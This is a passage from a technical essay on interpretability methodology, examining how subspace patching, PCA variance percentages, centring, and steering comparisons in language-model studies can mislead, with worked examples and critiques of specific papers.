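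Patching a learned direction often has a larger effect than the full patch. In CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as the full patch. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to the training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects after DAS has matched the full patch. They retrained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input and patched the last state before the output. This removed most of the excess across fourteen models. That state is a complete bottleneck in the residual stream, so following the advice to patch there does not by itself prevent the excess.

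PCA is not optimized to increase a patch's effect, but patching a PCA subspace can still by chance have a larger effect than the full patch. This happened, by a small margin, in Kantamneni and Tegmark's task of determining whether a number is odd or even.

A subspace intervention can also mislead when no direction is dormant. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". The neuron records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Patching from "woman" into "man" along a direction halfway between this neuron and the one that controls the verb's number would change "is" to "are". A researcher might conclude that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural.

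Unlike the dormant direction in GPT-2, the direction that controls the verb varies naturally, and the model uses it. The error is to connect it with gender. This error can occur in real models without the extra neuron, because they often have some direction that separates the sentences by gender. The researchers found such "parasite features" in pretrained models by training linear maps on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Requiring both directions to have plenty of variance would not have prevented the error.

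A similar error can occur with PCA, even though it involves no training. If the gender and number directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, any two perpendicular mixtures of them are equally valid principal components. If only one mixture were patched, a difference in gender would also change the value along the number direction. Patching the whole plane would avoid this, because each direction would take its own value from the source. This is one reason to trust a patch of a whole PCA subspace more than a patch of a single component.

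### Combinations that no prompt produces

A subspace patch can produce an unnatural activation even if it stays within directions that vary naturally. It combines some coordinates from one prompt with the rest from another, and there may be no prompt that produces both. Grant and colleagues prove this with a simple example. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius r. If the source is at the far right of the disc and the destination is at the top, patching only the horizontal coordinate gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They show that some patch of this kind leaves the natural set for any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. The same applies to principal components, because the value of one can limit the possible values of another even though they are uncorrelated over the data.

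Grant and colleagues tested three methods on language models: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS. All three produced activations whose distribution differed from the natural one by more than natural samples differed from each other. The methods still often had the intended effect on behaviour, and the researchers don't conclude that the methods are invalid.

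An unnatural activation can be considered harmless for many claims if later layers respond as though the unnatural part weren't there. For example, if the output depends only on the sign of a coordinate, changing the coordinate from 2 to 5 doesn't affect the output, even if 5 never occurs alongside the rest of the activation. But the same change could matter for a claim about an intermediate layer that responds to the coordinate's size.

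The main worry is about departures from natural activations that activate a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive for all natural activations of the relevant kind. In one example, a network assigns an activation to class A if any of three units is active. Natural members of class A activate the first or second unit, and members of class B activate none. After the difference between the class averages is added to the two B activations, the network classifies both as A. One activates the first unit, as a natural member of A might, but the other activates only the third unit, which no natural activation uses.

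The researchers then project the patched activations back onto the region between the two natural members of class A. The effect disappears, which they take to confirm that the unnatural activation was responsible. This inference is weaker than it looks because both projections land on the midpoint between the two A activations, where all three units are inactive, so the network doesn't classify even the average of class A as A. The projection also removes the effect that went through the first unit. An average of natural activations may itself be unnatural, which matters for all experiments that patch in centroids.

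An unnatural activation can also have effects that a test misses. In an extension of the example, the network normally chooses a third class only when a signal from the context exceeds 1, but after the patch it does so when the signal exceeds 0.75. An experiment in which the signal stayed below 0.75 would not reveal this change.

To reduce such departures, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the DAS objective that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. A small penalty brought the patched activations of a 7-billion-parameter language model closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. Grant and colleagues caution that the penalty lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

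Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a side effect of unnatural activations in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next number closely matched that distribution. The activations for distributions with means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve.

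The researchers then tried to shift the model's expected mean from 300 to 500. Moving the activations halfway along the straight line from the centroid for 300 to the centroid for 700 raised the mean, but it also made the predicted distribution much too wide. Moving them along the curve kept the predictions closer to the intended distribution. Anyone who checked only the mean would have judged the straight-line intervention a success.

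A variance threshold can't rule out this error, because any flat subspace that contains both centroids also contains the straight line between them, even if the subspace captures 100% of the variance. Sarfati and colleagues studied only lists of numbers, so it is unclear how often the problem arises in ordinary text, but it could arise in any curved representation.

Variance may be more useful when a researcher measures it locally. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) presents a method for removing a concept, such as gender, from a model's activations while preserving the rest. For each activation, the method finds the nearest natural activations and applies PCA to them. It then restricts the change to the leading local components, gives more weight to those with more variance, and limits the size of the change to a fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.

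In tests on text and images, this balanced removing the target concept and preserving others better than comparable changes without the restriction. The result supports keeping changes small and within directions along which nearby activations vary. It is only indirect evidence about causal claims, because Avitan and colleagues measured what classifiers could still detect in the activations, not how a model behaved afterwards.

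### Maps flexible enough to fit any hypothesis

If straight directions miss a curved representation, a natural response is to search with a nonlinear map. The map transforms the activation into new coordinates, the researcher patches some of those coordinates, and the inverse map turns the result back into an activation. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the map, any algorithm for a task will fit any network that solves it. The proof makes four further assumptions:

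- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- Some activation at each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.

These are fairly mild assumptions for a language model. Roughly, the theorem holds because an activation that identifies its input contains all the information the map needs to compute the hypothesised algorithm's output. The map can then produce an activation that makes the network give that output. Because the map does the computation, the patch succeeds whatever the network normally does.

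Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned. Nonlinear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John" in Pythia language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's ability during training.

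One could object that the nonlinear maps had memorised their examples. They worked on new sentences but failed when the test used names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new material can therefore expose some false fits, provided the material differs enough from the training data.

A fixed PCA projection is much less prone to this problem because its subspace isn't fitted to a hypothesis about the model's answers. The patch itself is linear and can copy coordinates from one activation to another, but it can't compute a new answer from them. Trained linear maps carry an intermediate risk, as the parasite features show, and Sutter and colleagues found that they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. A researcher can also reintroduce some of the flexibility by trying PCA at many layers, token positions, numbers of components and steering strengths and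 reporting only the best combination.

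## What the percentage is a percentage of

The percentages in the previous sections are shares of different totals. The 95% in GPT-2's 8 leading dimensions was a share of the variance across ordinary text. Bhalla and colleagues' 90% was of the variance across 150 temperature prompts at a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues' 95% was of the variance across 150 centroids. Researchers also apply PCA to the differences between paired activations, and to steering vectors, which they add to activations to change a model's output. "95% of the variance" is ambiguous unless one names the vectors, because the same subspace can hold 95% of the variance in one set of vectors and 2% in another.

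### Variance between and within classes

Suppose that each prompt belongs to a class, such as a weekday. Let m_c be the centroid of class c, n_c the number of prompts in it, and h̄ the mean over all prompts. The total squared distance from the mean then splits exactly into two parts:

Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − h̄‖² = Σ_c n_c ‖m_c − h̄‖² + Σ_c Σᵢ in c ‖hᵢ − m_c‖².

Divided by the number of prompts, the first term on the right is the between-class variance and the second is the within-class variance. There is no cross term, because the deviations from a centroid sum to zero within its class. The same split holds inside any subspace. If a fraction b of the total variance lies between classes, the subspace's overall share is

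r = b × (share of between-class variance) + (1 − b) × (share of within-class variance).

Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions and a total variance of 100, of which 2 is between weekdays and 98 is within them. Suppose also that a plane captures 95% of the between-weekday variance, and that the within-weekday variance is the same in every direction. The plane then captures 1.9 of the between-weekday variance and 98 × 2/4,096 ≈ 0.05 of the within-weekday variance, which is about 2% of the total.

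Averaging moves the share from one figure towards the other. A centroid of n independent prompts keeps the between-class differences but has only 1/n of the within-class variance, so the same plane's expected share of the variance across centroids rises with n:

| Prompts averaged per weekday | Plane's share of the variance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| No limit | 95% |

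These figures are for a fixed plane. PCA would give higher shares for small n because it would choose a plane that also fits the noise in the centroids.

The right denominator depends on the intervention. If a researcher sets the whole complement of the plane to its average, the activation loses about 98 units of variance, and the error bound for a threshold must use that figure rather than the centroid share of 95%. If the researcher instead adds the difference between two weekday centroids, as in the character-count experiments, the relevant variance is the 2 units between centroids, and the plane omits only 5% of it. For a patch between prompts, the relevant vectors are h_source − h. If the prompts differ only in the weekday, much of the variation due to wording cancels, and the plane may capture far more than 2% of the average squared difference.

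The split also depends on how one defines the classes. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) applies the same identity to a model's representations of numbers, grouped by their remainder after division by T. The difference between 3 and 5 counts as between-class variance when numbers are grouped by last digit (T = 10), but as within-class variance when they are grouped by parity (T = 2).

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) measured how the variance of activations was divided in 14 language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It grouped activations near the end of each model by the token that came next, then grouped the tokens into ten categories. In 13 of the models, 79–91% of the variance lay between contexts with the same next token, 4–13% between tokens in the same category, and 4–12% between categories. The exception was GPT-2 XL, where 28% lay between categories.

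Ten centroids span at most nine dimensions, so in each model a nine-dimensional subspace contains all the variance between categories. In Pythia-6.9B, this is 6.4% of the total. The rest is variance within categories, which should not be dismissed as noise. Abrahao argues that it stores information about the context, and about 60% of the models' prediction loss comes from choosing between tokens in the same category. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand training steps and fell to 5–7% by mid-training, while the models' predictions kept improving.

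### Shares of averages, steering vectors and neural recordings

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports the variance explained by the same components as a percentage of two different totals. Lu and colleagues asked three open models to play 275 characters, such as a ghost or a consultant, and averaged the activations over many responses to get a vector for each role. Capturing 70% of the variance across these role vectors took 4 components in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. But on 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the same components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the activation variance, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

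They also intervened along the difference between the model's default persona and the average of the other roles, a direction close to the first of these components. Pushing activations away from the default made the models more likely to fully take on a role.

Centroids can look much more orderly than the individual activations they average. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small Llama model on six datasets in turn and then asked it about people from each. In a two-dimensional projection, the six centroids lay on a straight line in the order of training. The individual activations appeared to overlap substantially, but a linear classifier still distinguished people in the first dataset from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, so the information was present despite the overlap in the plot. The straight line was partly a product of the projection,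 since another projection showed a slight curve.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre et al., 2026) also applied PCA to averages. The model gpt-oss-20b played a game in which it sampled four buttons and then had to identify the one biased towards red. For each level of reasoning effort, the researchers grouped activations from 50 games by round and by the model's choice in that round, then averaged each group. This gave 64 vectors, each covering about a dozen games on average. Four principal components captured 64% of the variance across these vectors under low effort and 61% under high effort.

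The averaging deliberately removed differences between games, so four components would probably capture less of the variance across individual games. This matters little for the main comparison, which measured distances to each choice's average activation in all 2,880 dimensions. The projection served mainly to illustrate the result. Guiomar and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and leave causal interventions to later work.

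In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure variance among steering vectors rather than activations. They propose that steering vectors work through a main axis and a plane at right angles to it. For each of 2,451 combinations of prompt and target concept in Gemma-2B-IT, they optimised 20 steering vectors with different limits on their length, then applied PCA to each set of 20. On average, the first three components held 79.2%, 11.9% and 4.0% of the variance, or 95.1% together.

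This 95.1% shows that the 20 solutions to one optimisation problem resemble each other, not that three dimensions capture the model's activations. Some of the resemblance was there from the start, because every optimisation began from a multiple of the same difference vector. The 20 starting vectors therefore lay on a line, and one component would have captured 100% of their variance.

Gao and colleagues compared their three directions with random ones and found that the steering loss varied much more along their own (a standard deviation of 3.43 against 1.16). This is evidence that the directions affect the output, but it doesn't show that 95% is a surprisingly high share for vectors made this way.

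At the other extreme, *Continuous multiplexed population representations of task context* (Hajnal, Tran and colleagues, 2023) reports on 196 neurons recorded in the primary visual cortex of eight mice. The mice saw a pattern and heard a tone at the same time, and had to work out which of the two currently determined whether licking would bring a reward. For each variable, the paper divides the variance between the average responses to its two values by the total variance of the population. The visual stimulus accounted for 1.89%, the tone for 2.66%, the context (which sense mattered) for 3.16%, and the mouse's choice for 1.24%.

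A linear decoder could still identify the context accurately, and the context signal was stronger when the mice performed well. The task variables made their largest relative contributions in the leading principal components, so a variable with 3% of the variance is not necessarily confined to the smallest ones. But Hajnal and colleagues did not intervene on the context signal, so their results do not establish that the mice relied on it.

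These percentages aren't directly comparable with those for language models. Neurons respond somewhat differently to each repetition of the same stimulus, which adds to the total variance. A language model computes essentially the same activation each time it processes the same prompt, so its within-class variance comes from differences between prompts in the same class.

### A few very large activations

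In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at a few tokens. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces these "massive activations" to a single coordinate in the input to one of the model's feed-forward networks. When that coordinate is extreme enough, the network's output contains a massive activation. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the affected token's activation then keeps nearly the same length and direction across inputs and through the middle layers. The resulting variance mostly reflects which tokens have massive activations and carries little information about the text.

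A very small fraction of outlier tokens can account for most of the total variance. Suppose 1% of tokens lie 100 units away from the rest along one direction, and the total variance is otherwise 1. The outliers add a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99 along that direction, which is 99% of the new total of 100.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured the leading component's share of the variance in the middle layer of several models, then repeated the PCA without the first token of each text. The study also tried omitting the special marker that some models normally receive before the text.

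| Model and input | All tokens | First token left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98% | 91% |
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 67% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start marker | 9% | 9% |

Leaving out the first token is enough for GPT-2 but not for Qwen-2.5-7B, which apparently has massive activations at other positions too. In a related model, Qwen3-8B, removing the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activation norms reduced the leading component's share of variance at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%.

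Some apparent disagreements between studies may arise because they included different tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that models with very large activations need only one or two components for 50–90% of the variance in their middle layers, while models without them need hundreds. It places Llama-3-8B in the second group, even though the closely related Llama-3.1-8B has 97% of its variance in one component in the table above.

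A high threshold gives little protection when one component holds most of the variance. If that component's share is w₁, and a projection captures it but misses a fraction u of everything else, the projection misses only (1 − w₁)u of the total. With w₁ = 0.99, it could miss all the remaining variance and still capture 99% of the total. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they captured 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the leading component.

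It makes sense for a study of weekdays to exclude the outlying tokens from the denominator, but those tokens may still matter to the model. Removing the leading component from the output of one early feed-forward network in Llama-3.1-8B raised the average loss per token from 2.6 to 10.9. The same kind of removal in GPT-2 hardly changed the loss.

### Subtracting the mean

PCA subtracts the mean before it measures variance. This is usually appropriate for activations, because the mean is what all the prompts share. For difference vectors, it can remove the concept being studied, as in the earlier example of refusal. If the average difference has length 10 and the mean squared deviation from it is 1, the average accounts for 99% of the mean squared length of the differences, but the differences may not vary along its direction.

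*Two bugs in repeng*, a blog post by bamdad about a software library for making steering vectors, describes a case in which PCA lost the concept completely. The post takes the activation for one fixed prompt, "Tell me about oceans.", and subtracts from it the activation for each of a list of baseline prompts. The fixed prompt contributes the same vector to every difference, so centring removes it. PCA then returns the leading component of the baseline prompts (cosine similarity 1.000 at every layer). When bamdad split the data in half, the directions PCA found in the two halves had a similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with 0.98 for the average difference.

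If researchers leave the mean in, a direction can account for most of the activations' average squared length without distinguishing any two prompts. For example, if activations have a mean of length 10 and a total variance of 1 around it, the direction of the mean accounts for at least 99% of their average squared length. Researchers who report a percentage should therefore state whether they subtracted a mean, and from which vectors.

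Centring can also create a pattern that looks like a discovery. If K vectors sum to zero and have the same length, the average cosine similarity between them must be −1/(K − 1), which follows from expanding the squared length of their sum. For seven weekdays this is −1/6, whether or not the days are evenly spaced. Abrahao withdrew some of his earlier evidence for a regular arrangement of categories because it relied on this average.

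### Small samples and held-out variance

After centring, N vectors sum to zero, so the others determine any one of them. They therefore span at most N − 1 dimensions, so N − 1 principal components always capture 100% of their variance. With 49 weekday prompts, for instance, 64 components capture all the variance by construction.

The limit is tighter for centroids. Seven weekday centroids span at most six dimensions, so the first two components must capture at least a third of their variance and the first five at least 83%, regardless of what the model has learned. This is one reason why six components for 150 character counts are more informative than five for seven weekdays would be.

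A better measure is the share of variance in data that played no part in finding the subspace. One computes the mean h̄ and the projection P from the first set of prompts, then applies both to new prompts:

held-out share = Σ ‖P(h − h̄)‖² / Σ ‖h − h̄‖².

If 49 independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions come from a distribution with equal variance in every direction, their 48 principal components capture 100% of the variance in that sample but only about 1.2% (48/4,096) of the variance in new vectors from the same distribution. The sample figure would also be 100% if the vectors came from a real and stable 48-dimensional structure, so distinguishing the two cases requires new vectors.

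The held-out prompts must differ enough from the prompts used to fit the projection. If a dataset contains many near-copies of each sentence, a random split puts copies on both sides, and the share of variance captured on the held-out prompts will be too high. A researcher could instead hold out a whole sentence template. If the analysis uses centroids, the researcher should split the prompts before averaging them, so that the two sets of centroids do not share the same noise.

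### High shares without meaningful structure

A projection can capture a large share of the variance because of general properties of the data that have little to do with the hypothesis. Researchers can measure this effect by calculating the same statistic for artificial data that have those properties but lack the proposed structure. Abrahao did this for clusters of tokens, which by some measures had seemed hundreds of times better separated than random groupings. Random points with the same covariance matrix, but no linguistic content, reproduced the separation to within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75. Real categories also affect the covariance matrix, so the remaining factor may understate what the models have learned.

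A random walk is a useful comparison for vectors that come in a natural order, such as activations from successive rounds of a game. Each point equals the previous point plus an independent random step with mean zero. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied such walks because researchers had been using PCA to plot how a network's weights change during training. They proved that in a long walk with many more dimensions than steps, the share of the k-th component is

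6 / (π²k²).

The walk adds up steps that have no preferred pattern over time. Adding up a wave with k half-cycles divides its size by roughly k and its variance by roughly k², so slow waves account for most of the walk's variance. The factor 6/π² makes the shares sum to 1.

Even when the walk has no favoured direction, the first component captures 60.8% of the variance and the second 15.2%, for a total of 76%. (The paper's text gives about 80%, which is a little high.) The first three components capture 83%, and the first twelve capture 95%.

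The projections also look orderly. The walk's position along the k-th component at step t of n is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the first two components trace a parabola when plotted against each other. A researcher could easily mistake this smooth arch for a curve that the network had learned.

Six components held 95% of the variance across Gurnee and colleagues' character counts, and the formula gives 91% for a random walk. In Todd and colleagues' version, three components held 96.8%, compared with 83% for a random walk. These centroids are not random walks, but the comparison suggests that much of the concentration could arise just because neighbouring counts have similar activations. This does not weaken the evidence that the models use these subspaces, which comes from the interventions. The four components in the button game held less than the 87% expected for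 one random walk, although its 64 averages do not form a single sequence.

Detecting a random walk requires holding out whole sequences, because a single held-out point lies close to its neighbours and so close to the fitted subspace. If the steps have equal variance in each of 10,000 dimensions, the two components that captured 76% of the variance in one walk will capture about 0.02% of the variance in an independent one.

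## What happens to the part of the activation outside the subspace

Two experiments can patch the same values into the same subspace and still get different results because one leaves the rest of the activation unchanged and the other overwrites it. The share of variance the subspace captures does not show which method a researcher used or whether the choice affected the result.

Suppose a model stores the weekday twice, once in the subspace and once in the complement. Its score for the original day over a new one is 0.4s + 0.6c, where s is the subspace's value and c is the complement's. Each value is 1 if that part holds the original day, −1 if it holds the new day, and 0 if the researcher has set that part to its average. The model gives the original answer when the score is positive.

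| Intervention | Preference | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 | Original |
| Patch the subspace, keep the complement | −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2 | Original |
| Patch the subspace, average the complement | −0.4 + 0 = −0.4 | New |
| Patch the subspace, replace the complement | −0.4 − 0.6 = −1 | New |
| Patch only the complement | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | New |

The subspace supplies 40% of the preference, yet it seems unable to change the answer if the researcher keeps the complement, and sufficient by itself if the researcher averages the complement. Replacing the complement also changes the answer, but it would have done so without patching the subspace. Two interventions can therefore be compared only if both treat the complement in the same way, which a recent study of steering did not do.

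### A curve compared with a straight line

Wurgaft and colleagues wanted to know whether the curved arrangement of concepts such as weekdays affects a model's behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the residual stream at layer 28 for the last token, a vector of 4,096 numbers. They reduced this vector to 64 principal components, computed a centroid for each correct answer, and fitted a spline (a smooth curve) through the centroids.

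They then moved the activation from one centroid to another in 50 steps, either along the spline or in a straight line. Along the spline, the most likely answer went through the days in order, such as from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle an unrelated token was sometimes more likely than any day.

To measure how natural these outputs were, the researchers fitted a second curve through the model's average outputs without intervention. The distance between an output distribution p and a point q on that curve is −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the two are identical. The researchers measured the distance from the output to the nearest point on the curve at each of the 50 steps. They called the sum of these distances the energy, so a lower energy means more natural outputs.

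| Task | Prompts | Energy along the spline | Energy along the straight line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | 84 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 48 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 909 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

The researchers concluded that steering works better when it follows the model's own geometry, but the two methods they compared also treated the part of the activation outside the subspace differently. Steering along the spline kept that part as it was for the prompt, while steering in a straight line replaced the whole activation. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary of the work for general readers by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes the comparison as one between a curve and a straight line and does not mention the part outside the subspace.

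Let E(path, complement) be the energy for a given path and treatment of the complement. On weekdays the researchers measured

E(straight, replaced) − E(curved, kept) = 0.93 − 0.34 = 0.59.

This difference is the sum of two effects:

- E(straight, replaced) − E(straight, kept), which is due to the complement
- E(straight, kept) − E(curved, kept), which is due to the curvature

E(straight, kept) was not measured, so the energies alone don't show how to divide the 0.59 between the two. Replacing the complement could have raised or lowered the energy, because it removes traces of the original answer but inserts an average that may itself be unnatural.

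With only 49 weekday prompts, the 64 components capture all of the variance. If the researchers fitted PCA to the same prompts they steered, every prompt had the same complement as the centroids, so keeping or replacing it made no difference. The whole 0.59 would then be due to curvature. The same applies to the 48 letter prompts, but not to the 909 age prompts.

The ratio is about as large for weekdays and letters as for ages, which suggests that the curvature explains most of the result. However, 49 prompts cannot define 64 components, so the procedure used on the small tasks may have differed from the description, and the argument is therefore not conclusive.

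Wurgaft and colleagues avoid the problem in another experiment, in which they trained a small network to predict the next frame of a simulation of a car trying to drive out of a valley. The network encodes each frame as only 64 numbers, and they fitted the spline in the full 64-dimensional space, which left no complement to treat differently. Moving the encoding along the spline produced frames in which the car moved smoothly up the hill, while moving it in a straight line produced blurred or ambiguously placed cars.

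They also report probabilities for the car's position, but these are weaker evidence. They calculated the probabilities from the distances between the activation and the centroids, so a path that left the curve would have looked unnatural however the network processed it.

### Searching for the path that gives natural outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the curve of natural outputs, such as the one from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. They started with a straight line between the two centroids and adjusted it at ten points. They called the result the pullback path and asked whether it resembled the spline through the activations.

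They measured the resemblance with an R² score, which is 1 if the pullback path lies exactly on the spline.

| Task | R² of the pullback path | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The path's bend towards the spline is cleaner evidence about curvature than the energies are. Every step of the search kept the prompt's own activation outside the subspace, so a change in how that part was treated cannot explain the bend.

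However, the experiment has two variance cutoffs of its own. The search could change only the first 32 of the 64 components, while the other 32 and the complement stayed at the prompt's values. It therefore could not have found an equally good path through directions with less variance.

The other cutoff is in the R² score. Before comparing the two paths, the researchers projected both onto the directions that capture 99% of the variance of the path along the spline. A spline through the seven weekday centroids stays within the six dimensions they span, so the score leaves out at least 26 of the 32 dimensions in which the search could move. A pullback path could score 1 by matching the spline in those six dimensions, even if it were far from it in the others.

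For months, letters and ages, the researchers added a small penalty to keep the length of the activations close to that of the centroids, because the search might otherwise drift towards unusually long activations as a "shortcut". This suggests that quite different activations can produce similar outputs. The pullback experiment therefore shows that a path resembling the spline works, but not that it is the only path that does.

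### The same comparison with the complement kept

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) tested their own steering method on the same four tasks and at the same layer. For comparison, they steered along a straight line and along a spline. This time both paths lay in the same 64 components and kept the part of the prompt's activation outside them. On weekdays the spline's advantage disappeared, with an energy of 0.1011 against 0.1014 for the straight line.

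Their own method trains an encoder, a small network that maps activations into a space where distances match the differences between the model's outputs. It then looks for the shortest path by that measure. The path runs through all 4,096 dimensions, and each step replaces the whole activation.

| Task | Energy, straight line | Energy, spline | Energy, learned path | Target probability at the end, complement kept | Target probability at the end, whole activation replaced |
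|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 | 0.049 | 0.202 |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 | 0.128 | 0.467 |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 | 0.138 | 0.785 |

The learned path gives much more natural outputs for weekdays and months but less natural ones for letters and ages, and it ends with a higher probability of the target in all four tasks. Oozeer and colleagues say the methods are "not apples-to-apples comparisons" because only theirs replaces the part of the activation outside the subspace, and they attribute part of its success at reaching the target to that difference.

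For the last two columns, the complement probably explains the whole difference. The search fixes both ends of the learned path at the centroids. The straight line and the spline end at the same centroid within the 64 components, so their probabilities are identical. At the end of the path, then, all three methods agree inside the subspace and differ only outside it. A straight line through all 4,096 dimensions would also end at the full centroid and give the weekday a probability of 0.202. The rise from 0.049 to 0.202 directly measures the complement's contribution and is not evidence about the learned geometry.

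Oozeer and colleagues also trained 22 encoders within the 64 components. None steered the model noticeably better than a straight line, so they concluded that their method depends on working with the full activation. But these encoders also kept the prompt's complement and had to end at the same point as the straight line. The method may need to search in more dimensions, or it may need to replace the complement, and this test cannot show which.

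The learned path may not even be curved. For weekdays, the researchers repeated the search using each direction's exact effect on the output, which they calculated by differentiating through the last layers. The two paths differed by an average of only 0.2% of the distance between their ends. They take this as evidence that the encoder is a good substitute for the exact calculation, but both searches started from a straight line, and the paths would also agree if neither had moved far from it.

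A straight line and a spline that replace the whole activation would settle much of this. Oozeer and colleagues name that control as a next step but have not run it. Between them, the two studies cover most of the possible combinations, but neither covers enough to separate the path from the complement:

| Path | Complement kept | Whole activation replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Oozeer and colleagues | Wurgaft and colleagues |
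| Spline | Both | Neither |
| Learned path | Oozeer and colleagues | Oozeer and colleagues |

### Why the two studies may disagree

It is tempting to combine the studies and conclude that Wurgaft and colleagues' result came from the complement, since the advantage of the spline vanished when both paths kept it. But the studies differ in several other ways:

- **Model.** Wurgaft and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B. Oozeer and colleagues name the instruction-tuned version in their main text and the ordinary version in an appendix.
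- **Prompts.** Wurgaft and colleagues list 49 weekday prompts with a single wording. Oozeer and colleagues used the same number of questions in many wordings, for a total of 1,029 prompts according to the main text and 245 according to an appendix.
- **Energy.** Wurgaft and colleagues add up the distances over 50 steps, while Oozeer and colleagues define the energy as an integral along the path. The absolute values may therefore be on different scales.

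The wording of the prompts seems the most likely explanation. 64 components can capture all the variation between weekday prompts that share a single wording, but with 21 wordings, some of the components have to capture differences in wording, so more of the variation falls outside the subspace. Steering to a centroid then replaces the part of the activation inside the subspace with an average over all the wordings, while the part outside still reflects one wording. No prompt produces this combination, which might be why the target weekday had a probability of only 0.049 at the end of the path.

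The equal energies on weekdays are weak evidence against curvature. Neither path reliably made the model predict a weekday, so the comparison can't show whether the route between weekdays matters. A weekday was the most likely token at only 4.0% of the steps along the straight line and 4.7% along the spline. At the end of the path, the target day was the most likely token for 6 of the 21 pairs of days.

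The other tasks are more informative. For letters, about 80% of the steps on both paths had a letter as the most likely token, and the energy was 11% lower along the spline. For ages, the right age was always the most likely token at the end, and the energy was 10% higher along the spline. These energy differences have opposite signs and are far smaller than the threefold differences Wurgaft and colleagues found.

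Energy is also an incomplete measure of steering because it depends on the distance to the nearest natural output, which may not be the intended one. An intervention that did nothing would therefore score very well. Neither energy nor the probability at the end measures how many intermediate values the model passes through. On ages, the spline made the model pass through 95% of the ages between the start and the target, compared with 14% for the learned path.

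### Language information outside a language subspace

The weekday studies show that the complement can affect the result, but they don't show what it contains. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) investigated the complement's contents for subspaces that are supposed to hold the language of a text. Earlier researchers had reported that weakening such a subspace in the middle layers improved a model's mathematics in several languages, and suggested that language interferes with a shared reasoning process.

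Punglia and colleagues gave four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters the same mathematics problems in eleven languages. For each problem, they subtracted the activation for one language from the activation for another and measured the fraction of the difference's squared length that lay in a subspace. They built one subspace from the average activation for each language. Ten dimensions are enough to contain all the variance between these eleven averages.

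On a separate set of 250 problems, however, this subspace captured only 24.0–44.8% of the translation differences at its worst layers, slightly past the middle of each model. A subspace built from the differences between translations of individual problems did little better, at 29.6–46.2%. In both cases, more than half of the variation lay outside the subspace. Adding dimensions helped only gradually. In one model, the share captured on held-out problems from the original dataset rose from 47.9% with ten dimensions to 74.0% with a hundred.

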